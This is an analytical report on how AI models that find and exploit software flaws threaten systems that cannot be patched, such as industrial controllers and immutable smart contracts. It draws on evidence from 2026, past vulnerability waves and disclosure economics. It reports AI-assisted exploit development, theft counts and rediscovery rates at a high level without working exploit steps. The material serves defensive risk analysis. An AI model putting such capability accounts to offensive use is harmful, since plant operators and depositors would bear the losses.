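Industrial controllers are harder to attack than contracts or browsers. In September 2026 Forescout described an attempt to use Claude to help adapt one of its own exploits from one PLC to a similar one by the same manufacturer. The researchers had the working exploit, the firmware and the physical device, but no source code. The final stage took eight hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. A researcher had to steer Claude away from dead ends and supply missing analysis throughout. A later attempt to extend the exploit permanently destroyed the controller.

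Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, so the test shows little or no jump for this kind of device. But the model that wrote the exploit was Claude Opus 4.6, which produced two Firefox exploits where Mythos Preview produced 181, and a stronger model might need less help. Once the exploit worked, the model produced two variants in 12 minutes. Most of the work was in understanding one particular device, so the work per device would fall quickly if models became good at that step.

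The difficulty should give plant owners little comfort in the meantime, because the attackers who disrupted Minnesota's water systems in July 2026 probably needed no exploit.

### Wider access

CERT-EU regards the spread of access to these abilities as possibly the most consequential change. Most owners of old systems would have less to fear if only a few companies and governments could use them. CERT-EU's staff used publicly available models to build a system that consistently found real, exploitable flaws in production-grade applications, and CERT-EU expects that any well-resourced attacker could do the same. It also cites FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited skills that used largely AI-generated attack tools and briefly became the world's most prolific user of ransomware.

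FunkSec is weaker evidence of a jump in attack capability than it looks. Ransomware locks a victim's files after a break-in, and writing it does not require finding new flaws. The case shows that AI helps unskilled criminals build tools, but not whether they can find a flaw in a contract or a router.

Open-weight models matter more because anyone can download them and run them without the developer watching. CERT-EU reports that one of them, Kimi K2.5, matched leading closed models on cybersecurity tasks. In Huang and colleagues' smart contract tests, its successor, Kimi K2.6, recovered only 3.6% of the real attackers' profit. But DeepSeek V4 Pro recovered 36.6% at $0.37 per case, compared with 43.7% at $2.39 for GPT-5.5. For smart contracts, at least, the best freely available model was close to the best commercial one by June 2026.

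### How long defenders have

A common measure of the defenders' position is time to exploit, the number of days between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw. Google's *M-Trends 2026* report puts the mean at minus seven days, compared with 63 days in 2018, according to CERT-EU. Attacks therefore began, on average, a week before the patch came out. Large organisations usually take 30 to 60 days to install a patch, so on this measure attackers have a head start of several weeks.

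CERT-EU concludes that exploitation "typically" occurs before a patch exists, which a mean cannot establish. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after their patches appeared and a tenth 100 days before its patch, the mean would be about minus seven days, although nine of the ten attacks came after the patch. The measure also covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited.

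It is also hard to attribute the fall to the models of 2026, because *M-Trends 2026* draws on investigations from 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. Much of the decline from 63 days must have other causes, and attackers were already getting faster when the new models arrived.

The usual time measures start or stop when a patch is released, so they don't work for systems that cannot be patched. Owners of these systems need to know how long a flaw stays undiscovered and how quickly someone can exploit it once it is found. Nobody can directly observe how long flaws stay undiscovered, and the thefts of the past year are the closest substitute.

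### Thefts from old contracts in 2026

CertiK, a blockchain security company, counted 73 thefts in the first half of 2026 that exploited the code of contracts at least a year old, compared with 45 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be more than triple the 2025 total, as one would expect if attackers were finding latent flaws faster.

Other figures suggest a smaller problem. Hacken, another blockchain security company, attributed about 88% of the value stolen in the second quarter of 2026 to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. In those cases thieves took control of the credentials or computers around a contract and did not need a flaw in its code. Haseeb Qureshi, an investor at the crypto venture firm Dragonfly, called the feared wave of AI-driven exploits a false alarm.

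CertiK and Hacken can both be right, because CertiK counted thefts and Hacken measured the money stolen. When searching for flaws takes little effort, small, forgotten contracts become worth attacking, so the number of thefts could rise steeply while the total stolen hardly moved. One very large theft using stolen keys can also lower flawed code's share of losses in a quarter when code exploits are becoming more common. Hacken's percentage therefore doesn't show that code exploits were rare or falling.

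Some of the increase in CertiK's count may come from causes other than a jump in attack capability, and the published counts don't separate them out. The number of contracts more than a year old grows every year, although it is unlikely to have tripled. Developers often copy one another's code, so a single flaw can lead to several thefts. Investigators may also have paid more attention to old contracts once people started worrying about AI.

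Qureshi's judgement fits the money lost in that quarter better than it fits the risk to old contracts. An immutable contract without an admin key has no key for a thief to steal, so much of what Hacken describes does not threaten it, but it is exposed to the kind of theft CertiK counts. The owner of an upgradeable contract has more reason to worry about key theft.

### Why AI use is hard to prove

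None of these counts shows how many of the thieves used AI, because the record of an attack contains what the attacker did and very little about how they worked it out. Investigators can replay a theft on a blockchain step by step, but the transactions would look the same whether a person had studied the contract for months or a model for an hour.

Attack code sometimes carries signs that a model wrote it, such as unusually tidy explanations. Even then, the attacker might have found the flaw by hand and used a model only to write the code. A careful attacker can also remove the signs. An AI company can search its records for conversations that resemble an attack, but it has no records of what someone does with an open-weight model on their own computer.

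Forescout notes that in May 2026 Google reported what it believes was the first real attack that used an AI-generated exploit for a zero-day. Such attacks may have been rare until then, or investigators may have missed earlier ones.

The scan by Xiao and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. Four days after their agents found one of the two new flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. The researchers had worked only on a private copy of the chain, so the attacker could not have followed their transactions. An automated search could have found the flaw in that time, but so could a person who makes a living by checking new tokens, and the sum is small enough to be plausible in either case.

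If a few skilled people are behind the rise in thefts from old contracts, the thefts may decline when those people move on or the police catch them. If the cause is cheaper searching for flaws, each new generation of models will bring smaller and older contracts within attackers' reach.

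## What past waves of mass vulnerability show

Several times in the past, a great many computer systems have become easy to attack, or likely to fail, within a short time. Most services kept running, and people who expect the same after the 2026 jump in attack capability usually point to that record. How far it applies to systems that cannot be patched depends on how closely the earlier episodes resemble a sudden jump. Four variables matter most:

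- Warning time: how long defenders know about a problem before it starts to do damage.
- Changeability: whether anyone can alter the flawed part.
- Central reach: whether one party, such as a phone maker, can send the fix to every device, or thousands of owners must each act.
- Attacker speed: how quickly the means to exploit the problem spread beyond a few experts.

An immutable contract can do badly on all four. Its users may not learn of a flaw until funds are stolen, nobody can change the code or distribute a fix, and anyone can rent a capable AI model.

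### The year 2000: a deadline known in advance

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read the year 2000 as 1900. Engineers expected wrong bills, failed payments and stalled equipment. Every owner could know the failure date years ahead, and no attacker was involved.

American government and business spent about $100 billion preparing for Y2K, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The committee listed hundreds of failures, including delayed Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system. Owners corrected most of them quickly, and none caused serious disruption. The count is incomplete because companies and countries had no incentive to report problems. Thirty-two countries officially reported no failures, although reliable news services described many incidents there.

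The committee judged the spending necessary, but it was assessing a campaign it had helped to lead. To its surprise, countries that started late also had little trouble. It suggested that they had borrowed the early starters' tools and experience, and that many had set their computers' clocks back as a stopgap. The danger may also have been smaller than people had feared. Nobody can now tell how much each explanation accounts for, because every comparable country took some action.

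Embedded chips were the closest thing to unpatchable systems in this episode. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The chips did well mainly because very few had the fault, so the episode provides little evidence about how faulty devices fare when nobody can repair them. It does show how wrong forecasts can be when nobody has counted the devices. In February 1999, the same Senate committee wrote that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000 because the data did not exist.

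### Fuzzing: cheap discovery in repairable code

Fuzz testing is the closest precedent for a drop in the effort needed to find flaws. In the late 1980s, Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to standard Unix programs and made a quarter to a third of them crash or hang. When the group repeated the test in 1995, many of the flaws it had reported five years earlier were still there.

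Much better tools came later. In 2013 Michał Zalewski, a security researcher at Google, released a free fuzzer that tracks which parts of a program each input reaches and uses this to choose the next input. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects and reports the results privately to their maintainers. By August 2023 it had helped maintainers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects.

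Fuzzing therefore became a defensive routine, but this took more than 25 years and depended on maintainers who could act on the reports.

Years of fuzzing removed only the kinds of flaw that fuzzing could find, so even the most thoroughly fuzzed programs kept some flaws. FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, has been a favourite target of fuzzing researchers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in it that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed since 2010, until Anthropic's model found it. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

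### Heartbleed: fast patching, then a plateau

In March 2014 a Google researcher found a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the web uses. It let a stranger read parts of a server's memory, which might hold passwords or the private key that proves a website's identity. About two weeks later, the security firm Codenomicon found the same flaw, now known as Heartbleed. OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April. Google and a few other companies had patched early, but several large software suppliers learned of the flaw only when everyone else did.

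Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the internet repeatedly after the flaw was disclosed. They estimated that 24 to 55% of the encrypted websites among the million most popular had been vulnerable. All but five of the 100 most popular sites were safe within a day, and the top 500 were safe within two. The first attack attempt in their traffic records came less than 22 hours after disclosure. They logged 5,948 attempts, but about two-thirds came from a single public service that let people test servers for the flaw, so the total overstates the number of attackers.

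Progress then slowed sharply. The vulnerable share of encrypted sites in the top million fell from 11.5% two days after disclosure to 3.1% on 4 June, mostly in the first two weeks. Roughly a quarter of the sites vulnerable on the second day were therefore still vulnerable after eight weeks.

Central control of many machines sped up patching. On 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted machines on the internet fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because a few hosting companies patched many of their machines within hours of each other.

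Durumeric and colleagues also ran an experiment on networks that still had vulnerable machines. They randomly divided the networks' contacts into two groups and emailed one group nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts in the first group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% in the group still waiting, a relative increase of 47%.

That result is real but modest, since a contact counted as having begun to patch once even one of its listed machines was safe. In a separate comparison, only 0.36% of the vulnerable machines the researchers could recheck became safe between 24 April and 1 May. The comparison left out any machine whose certificate had changed, which probably excluded some of the more careful owners, but the remaining machines were clearly being fixed slowly.

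The experiment also left out embedded devices, which matter most here. The scan of 24 April found 588,686 vulnerable machines, and 56% of them, about 330,000, were embedded devices. Affected products included printers, security cameras, firewalls and units that give remote access to industrial controllers. Durumeric and colleagues did not email anyone about embedded devices because administrators probably had no way to patch many of them. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about how these devices fared.

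Patching also did not protect a site whose private key had already been stolen, because the thief could keep impersonating the site until its owner replaced the key. Of the popular sites that were vulnerable on 9 April, 73% patched within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates, and 14% of those reused the old key, which made the replacement pointless. Owners of more expensive certificates with extra identity checks did somewhat better, but *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) reports that 67% of the vulnerable ones had still not been reissued weeks later.

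The number of vulnerable machines can also fall without many of them being patched. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a study of internet-exposed computers that run AI models with the program Ollama, found curves much like Heartbleed's. Tracking individual addresses showed that at most 2.9% of those running outdated versions had upgraded in place. Most of the improvement came from old machines disappearing and new ones arriving. Such turnover could account for part of the slow decline after Heartbleed, but not for the first days, when owners clearly rushed to patch.

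Heartbleed led to a serious search for other flaws in OpenSSL. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) counted 66 reported vulnerabilities in about 16 years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. All but five of the 91 found from 2014 to 2016 were in code older than Heartbleed. The rate then fell to about seven a year, close to its level just before 2014, and the flaws were less severe. Absorption should work this way, with people searching hard for the backlog of latent flaws and removing it. But some of the backlog remained, including flaws that AISLE's AI system had found in OpenSSL by January 2026.

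### Mirai: devices with no practical update path

Mirai was malware that took over home routers, cameras and video recorders by logging in with factory-set passwords. It used them to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) traces its growth from August 2016. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000. In September it hit the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs with one of the largest floods then on record. In October an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

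Mirai's code appeared on a public forum on 30 September 2016, and competing groups soon ran their own versions. Infections peaked at about 600,000 devices at the end of November. The techniques were simple, so people with little skill could use them within weeks.

Weak factory passwords had long been a known problem, but the owners of these devices could do little about it. Many devices had no practical way to receive updates, and some had passwords built into the firmware that an owner could not change. Hangzhou Xiongmai, a Chinese maker of camera parts, said it would recall some products sold in the United States. Deutsche Telekom, by contrast, could update its customers' routers remotely. When one version of Mirai attacked the routers through a flaw in their remote management system and caused an outage, the company quickly sent them an automatic software fix.

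Infections then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. That figure counts only infected devices, not all vulnerable ones. Restarting a device removed Mirai but did not change its password.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* describes a randomised trial with 220 infected customers of an internet provider. When the provider cut customers off from most of the internet and showed them instructions, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days. Emails alone had no observable effect. Emails about Heartbleed did have an effect, probably because they went to people whose job was running networks. Between 58% and 74% of the customers who got no message also lost the infection, perhaps because they happened to restart the device. Only 5% of the cleaned-up customers were infected again in the next five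 months, although Mirai reinfected similar devices in the laboratory within minutes. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

The trial shows that a provider can act on devices it cannot patch, because it controls the connection, but not that those devices became safe. In 2019 the security company Kaspersky still attributed 21% of infections on connected devices to Mirai.

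### EternalBlue and WannaCry: a state's tool, released at once

In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a cache of cyber weapons from the US National Security Agency. It included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue a month later, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight the WannaCrypt ransomware attacks*. The leak is a clear example of a jump in attack capability, because it gave any criminal an exploit that only a wealthy state had possessed. But Microsoft had issued a patch for supported versions of Windows in March, a month before the leak.

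WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017 and spread by itself between unpatched computers. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a review by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, of the damage to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and related services. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without being infected, often because they had shut down systems as a precaution. Five hospitals diverted emergency patients. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500.

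Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so most of the damage came from systems that could have been patched. On 17 March and again on 28 April, the NHS's digital agency had told trusts to install the patch, but nobody had a formal way to check whether they had. The agency had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, which no longer received ordinary updates. These included MRI scanners that only the manufacturer could update. The National Audit Office found that trusts could have protected these machines by isolating them from the rest of the network, although staff might then have had to move results by hand. It also reported that managing internet-facing firewalls would have protected every infected organisation, whether or not it had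 patched.

Microsoft offered the patch to everyone still running Windows XP, Windows 8 or Windows Server 2003, a move its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) called a "highly unusual step". Until then it had supplied updates for these versions only to customers with special support contracts. Most Windows XP owners had therefore been unable to get patches because of a company policy, which Microsoft could reverse in a day. Makers of other discontinued products could also release patches if they are still in business.

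Luck also limited the damage. On the evening of 12 May a security researcher activated a kill switch in the malware, which stopped it from locking more devices. On 27 June NotPetya, another piece of malware, used the same exploit among other methods. It badly disrupted companies including the shipping line Maersk, and US officials later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) reports that 20% of organisations still lacked the March patch six months after disclosure and that this made the WannaCry outbreak worse. But WannaCry struck only two months after the patch, so the six-month figure cannot explain the outbreak. It may show how slowly organisations finished patching.

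### Spectre and Meltdown: a hardware flaw softened in software

Modern processors save time by starting work before it is clear whether it's needed, then discarding the results if it isn't. Researchers discovered that the discarded work leaves traces that one program can use to infer another program's data. They called two forms of the problem Spectre and Meltdown. The affected chips included nearly every Intel processor of the previous two decades.

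Companies could not rewire chips already in computers, but they could change the software around them. Google's researchers warned the processor makers in June 2017, so the large companies had about seven months to prepare before the public learned of the flaws on 3 January 2018. Academic groups also found the flaws independently. Operating system makers separated programs' memory more strictly, browser makers made precise timing harder, and Intel altered its microcode, a small layer of replaceable instructions inside the processor.

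These changes were compensating controls, and they slowed computers down. Microsoft expected slowdowns of less than 10% on computers from 2016 onwards, which most users would not notice, and larger ones on older machines and busy servers. On 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing some of its new microcode because computers were restarting unexpectedly. In April it dropped plans to update several older processor families, partly because customers mostly used these chips in closed systems, which were less exposed to attack.

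No mass attack through either flaw has become public. An attacker has to run code on the victim's machine and usually gets only small amounts of data slowly, so thieves had easier ways to steal data. Related flaws kept appearing for years, and each needed further changes.

The episode is encouraging about permanent flaws, but only where a few companies control a changeable layer around the flawed one. Many industrial controllers have such a layer in the plant's own network, but users of an immutable smart contract don't control one.

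### The argument from past absorption

People often infer that because defenders coped with earlier waves, they will cope with this one. Carlini and colleagues, who built and tested Mythos Preview, make this argument cautiously. They note that early fuzzers helped attackers, as people had feared, but later became a mainstay of defence. They expect that powerful language models will also "eventually" favour defenders, after a transition that may be "tumultuous". One reason they give is that developers will use the models to fix flaws before new code ships, but that does not protect code already deployed.

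Some sceptics deny that the current wave is unusual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. If they are right, defenders have less to deal with, but that question is separate from what past waves show.

For unpatchable systems, the historical argument needs four premises:

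1. Defenders absorbed the earlier waves.
2. They did so even where nobody could install a patch.
3. The remembered waves are a fair sample.
4. The present jump resembles them in the ways that matter.

The first premise is true if "absorbed" means that the internet, hospitals and banks kept working, but it is much weaker if it means that defenders closed the flaws. Repairs stalled within two weeks of Heartbleed, Mirai was still spreading three years after it appeared, and EternalBlue did more damage after WannaCry had made it widely known. Society often absorbed a permanent increase in risk, and the harm fell on particular people, including system owners and the patients whose appointments the NHS cancelled.

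The second premise has the least support. In these episodes unpatchable systems came through for reasons that had little to do with patching:

- Very few embedded chips had the year 2000 fault.
- Microsoft still had a patch for Windows XP and chose to release it.
- Software makers could shield flawed processors from outside.
- Mirai used its victims' devices to attack other people, so an infected camera usually kept working and its owner lost little.

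Roughly 330,000 embedded devices were still vulnerable to Heartbleed in late April 2014, and no measurement shows how many were ever repaired. Most are probably out of use by now, because hardware wears out and people replace it. Such turnover has removed a lot of old risk, but it doesn't help with an immutable contract, which never wears out and may hold more money each year.

The third premise fails partly because publicity helped defenders. Durumeric and colleagues compared Heartbleed with a 2008 flaw in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, that had made encryption keys easy to guess. Owners fixed Heartbleed somewhat faster, and the researchers suspected that its publicity had helped. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) reports on a less remembered flaw in encryption keys. Of the computers still vulnerable four days after its disclosure, 30% remained vulnerable about six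 months later. Asghari, Ciere and Van Eeten found in 2015 that nearly a million machines still carried the Conficker worm, six years after defenders had taken over the system that controlled it. If AI models find thousands of serious flaws in a year, most will get no publicity, so the forgotten cases may be a better guide than Heartbleed.

A sample of famous episodes can also be too pessimistic, since it leaves out dangers that never caused a crisis and tends to leave out orderly repairs, such as Estonia's 2017 response to weak chips in its identity cards. A few cases chosen because people remember them still can't establish a success rate.

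The fourth premise, that the present jump resembles the earlier waves, depends on the kind of system:

| Episode | Warning time | Could anyone change the flawed part? | Could one party push the fix? | How fast attackers gained the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 | Years | Usually; some chips only by replacement | No | No attacker involved |
| Fuzzing | Years, as tools improved | Yes, in maintained software | Sometimes | Gradually, over decades |
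| Heartbleed | None for most operators | Yes on servers, often no on devices | Only within large hosting companies | Within a day |
| Mirai | Years, but of little use to owners | Rarely | Rarely; Deutsche Telekom could | Weeks after the code became public |
| WannaCry | Two months from the patch | Yes on Windows 7; on XP only if Microsoft allowed it | Partly, through automatic updates | At once, with the leak |
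| Spectre and Meltdown | Seven months for the large companies | No, but the software around it | Largely | Slowly |

The argument from history is reasonable for web browsers and cloud services in 2026, because they resemble the favourable cases here. Their makers can change the code and send out the fix, and may have had early access to the new models.

An old industrial controller or household device is closer to the devices Mirai infected, but harder to defend in one way. Mirai relied on one simple weakness that was easy to describe and search for. When flaws are easier to discover, attackers can find a different one in each product, so defenders won't have a single weakness to scan for or a single warning to send.

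None of the six episodes is a good match for an immutable contract. A hospital could unplug its scanners, restore its records and see its patients a week late, but users of an emptied contract normally never get their money back.

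## Unknown flaws, secrecy and disclosure when no fix can follow

People who expect better flaw-finding tools to help defenders in the end usually argue that a program contains a finite number of flaws, and that defenders can search for them as well as attackers can, sometimes getting the new tools first. If defenders fix each flaw they find, the argument goes, fewer remain until attackers have little left to use. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, describes this as the basic case for looking for flaws at all, and then questions it.

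Finding a flaw in an unpatchable system doesn't leave the next attacker with fewer to find, because the flaw can't be removed. Knowledge of the flaw can leak, other people can discover it independently, and nobody can make it unknown again. The search may still be worthwhile, since plant operators who know of a flaw can put a barrier in front of the controller, and depositors can withdraw their money.

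### Whether flaws run out

Even in software that makers repair, the stock of flaws may shrink very slowly. Rescorla used a NIST database to count the flaws reported in each quarter after the release of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. If the flaws were running out, reports should have become rarer as the systems aged, but the counts showed no reliable decline. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear fall in reports. Under the reading of the data most favourable to depletion, flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years, and Rescorla could not rule out that there was no depletion at all.

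Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, objected that the database left out many flaws and that its dates could be wrong by several months. A year later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* used a better record, the change history of the OpenBSD operating system, to establish when each flaw entered the code and when the developers repaired it. Of the 140 flaws reported in seven and a half years, 62% were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that people had found about 68% of the old flaws by the end. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine, and found that both became less vulnerable.

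Maintained software probably improves with age, although OpenBSD is a favourable case. Ozment and Schechter chose it because its developers had long put security first, and even there people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws. They also could not measure how hard people were searching. Reports can become rarer because few flaws remain, or because searchers have found everything their methods can find. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic's model found in 2026 dates from around the start of their study period, and the searching during that period did not find it.

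### How often two people find the same flaw

A flaw that only a defender knows about does no harm until an attacker finds it too. Rescorla thought this unlikely, because two searchers will seldom find the same flaw if a program has a very large number of them and people find them in random order.

Later studies found more overlap than that reasoning suggests. Ozment found that just under 8% of the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 had more than one credited finder. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the American research organisation RAND, used the records of a private group that develops exploits to examine more than 200 of its exploits from 2002 to 2016. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stock. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

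The highest rediscovery rates come from Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*. They examined 2,679 serious flaws in Chrome, Android, Firefox and OpenSSL, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two independent parties had reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL's rate was only 3.5%, but its records are incomplete. For example, they list only one of the two parties that found Heartbleed.

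RAND's rate may be lower because groups that build exploits for private use look for different flaws than people who report flaws to makers. The records behind the rate are also a small sample that outsiders can't check.

Both kinds of study probably understate the risk to an unpatchable system. Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if somebody reported it, and people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. Their measurements therefore mostly cover the weeks or months before a fix. If no fix ever comes, other people can find and use the same flaw for as long as the system is in use. Ablon and Bogart found that the overlap rose to 40% when they treated all 14 years as a single interval. For an industrial controller that stays in service for 10 to 15 years, that figure is a better guide than any yearly rate, but it still leaves out any government or criminal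 group that found one of the flaws and kept quiet.

Ablon and Bogart call some undisclosed flaws "immortal" because they are in products that their makers no longer update, so the flaws will last as long as anyone runs those products.

### What AI search may have changed

Rescorla's low estimate of how often flaws are rediscovered depends on his assumption that people find flaws in random order, because different researchers examine different parts of a program. He acknowledged that if people found flaws in a fixed order, another researcher would soon find any flaw that the first one kept secret. Many people now use the same few AI models to search the same code, so their searches are probably more alike than human searches were.

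Maintainers of open-source software are seeing more cases of different people reporting the same flaw. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), said the Linux kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and by the spring of 2026 got five to ten a day, most of them correct. Two people now reported the same flaw every day, which Tarreau described as "something that never happened before". Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, has also complained about duplicates, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an email discussion among maintainers, quotes Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who saw independent groups using language models report the same flaw while it was still secret.

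These accounts don't establish a new rediscovery rate. Duplicates would become more common even if people searched at random, because there are so many more reports. The Linux kernel also attracts far more searchers than the firmware of an old pump controller. But more searchers and more similar tools both raise the rate, and the older studies measured a period with far fewer searchers, whose tools were much less alike.

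This example uses made-up numbers, not estimates for any real system, to show how much the search rate matters. Suppose a program contains ten latent flaws, and people find each one at a rate of 0.01 a year. The combined rate is 0.1 discoveries a year, so the chance that someone finds at least one flaw within a year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. If searching becomes twenty times as effective, the combined rate rises to 2 a year and the chance rises to 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%.

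At the higher rate, people would find about six of the ten flaws within five years. If the maker of a program fixed each one, four would remain, whereas an immutable contract would still have all ten, with six of them known to somebody. The calculation assumes that discoveries are independent and the rate is constant, and it doesn't distinguish friendly searchers from thieves.

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier thinks that AI tools could find and patch most flaws in new software during development, which would favour defenders. He is less hopeful about legacy software, such as the code in connected household devices and industrial equipment, because much of it has no security team and some of it cannot be patched. He also doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, since a patch needs broader testing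 and a better understanding of the system. If defenders can find flaws in legacy software but can't reliably fix them, he expects attackers to concentrate there.

### Secrecy as a defence

The owner of a system that cannot be patched might prefer that nobody search it for flaws, because knowledge of a flaw cannot be taken back. Owners can discourage searching by keeping the code or design secret. AI developers can also limit who uses their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but this only delays discovery until similar models are widely available.

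On Ethereum, a contract's bytecode is always public, but the developer decides whether to publish the source code. Without the source, a reader has to work out what the program does from its machine instructions, which used to take a skilled person a long time. Blockchain users call such a contract "unverified" because there is no published source to check against the code on the chain.

Chainalysis, a company that traces payments on blockchains, reported in June 2026 that it had linked $36.7 million in losses to contracts whose source code was never published. Truebit, a project for checking computations done outside the blockchain, accounted for $26.2 million of this.

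The Truebit loss shows that keeping source code unpublished doesn't keep thieves out. The total is weaker evidence on whether secrecy makes theft more or less likely, because about 71% of it comes from one project and the other losses add up to only $10.5 million. A fair comparison would need to include the unverified contracts that thieves have left alone and the rate of theft from contracts with published code.

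Secrecy probably still delays attacks on device firmware somewhat. When Forescout tried to adapt an exploit to a similar controller without the source code, the model needed constant help from an expert. But Schneier expects that AI tools will soon be able to find flaws with only a copy of the shipped product. Smart contracts are likely to lose this protection sooner, because they are much shorter than most firmware and anyone can copy them from the blockchain.

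Keeping the source secret also deters friendly researchers more than thieves. A thief who works through the bytecode may get everything in the contract, while a researcher gets a reward at most, and often nothing. The harder the code is to read, the more likely it is that only thieves will bother. Secrecy also keeps depositors from reading the source before they pay in.

### Whom to tell, when and in how much detail

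People who find a flaw usually agree with the product's maker to keep it secret until a fix is ready, a period called an embargo. Many finders also set a deadline. Ozment reports that CERT/CC gave makers 45 days, with extensions for difficult cases, and describes economic models in which makers without a deadline take too long. But a deadline works by pressing the maker to produce a patch, and if no patch is possible, it can only lead to a warning or a replacement product.

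AI search has made embargoes less reliable even where a fix is coming. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a maintainer who is tempted to assume that anyone could find what a language model has found, and to stop embargoing such flaws. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that a finder and the Linux security team agreed to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret until 12 May 2026, but an unrelated person accidentally disclosed it on 7 May, before all the patches were ready. That person may not have found it independently, because part of the fix was already visible in the public code and may have revealed the flaw.

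Rescorla set out the choice between disclosure and silence as a comparison of costs. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Announcing it leads to a wave of public attacks, with a cost of C_pub. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw independently, which happens with probability p. In that case the attacker exploits it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, and the public wave follows anyway. Announcing the flaw reduces the expected harm only if:

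p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If p is 12.7%, the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found, secret attacks would have to do nearly seven times as much harm as public ones to justify an announcement. If p is 50%, they would only have to do slightly more harm than public ones.

Rescorla assumed that a fix comes out with the announcement. Without one, public attacks go on for longer because no machines are patched, which favours silence. But attackers also have the rest of the system's life to find the flaw, so p is higher, which favours an announcement. In the made-up example above, any one flaw has an 18% chance of discovery within a year at the higher rate, and an 86% chance within ten.

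The answer also depends on what the people who receive the warning can do:

| Who learns of the flaw | Industrial controller or card system | Immutable contract |
|---|---|---|
| The maker only | Can warn customers and redesign later models | May no longer exist, and cannot change the code |
| Owners or depositors, privately | Can add barriers or plan a replacement, but a large group will probably leak | Often anonymous, so a private warning may reach few of them |
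| The public, without the method | Reaches owners whom nobody could list, but tells attackers where to look | Starts a race between depositors and thieves |
| The public, with the method | Lets others check the claim and test defences, but also helps unskilled attackers | Makes the thieves' side of the race easier |

### The MIFARE Classic case

A Dutch court had to weigh these arguments in 2008, in a case about MIFARE Classic, a contactless card chip made by the Dutch company NXP. Transport operators used the chip in travel cards, including London's Oyster card, and many organisations used it in building passes. A cipher that NXP kept secret protected the chip's exchanges with card readers. In December 2007 the researchers Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had reconstructed much of the cipher by examining the chip.

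In March 2008, researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen showed that the cipher was weak enough for them to copy a card. They informed the Dutch government and NXP, and planned to publish a scientific paper in October. NXP could not repair the cards already in use because the cipher was built into the chip. It asked a court in Arnhem to block the paper's publication.

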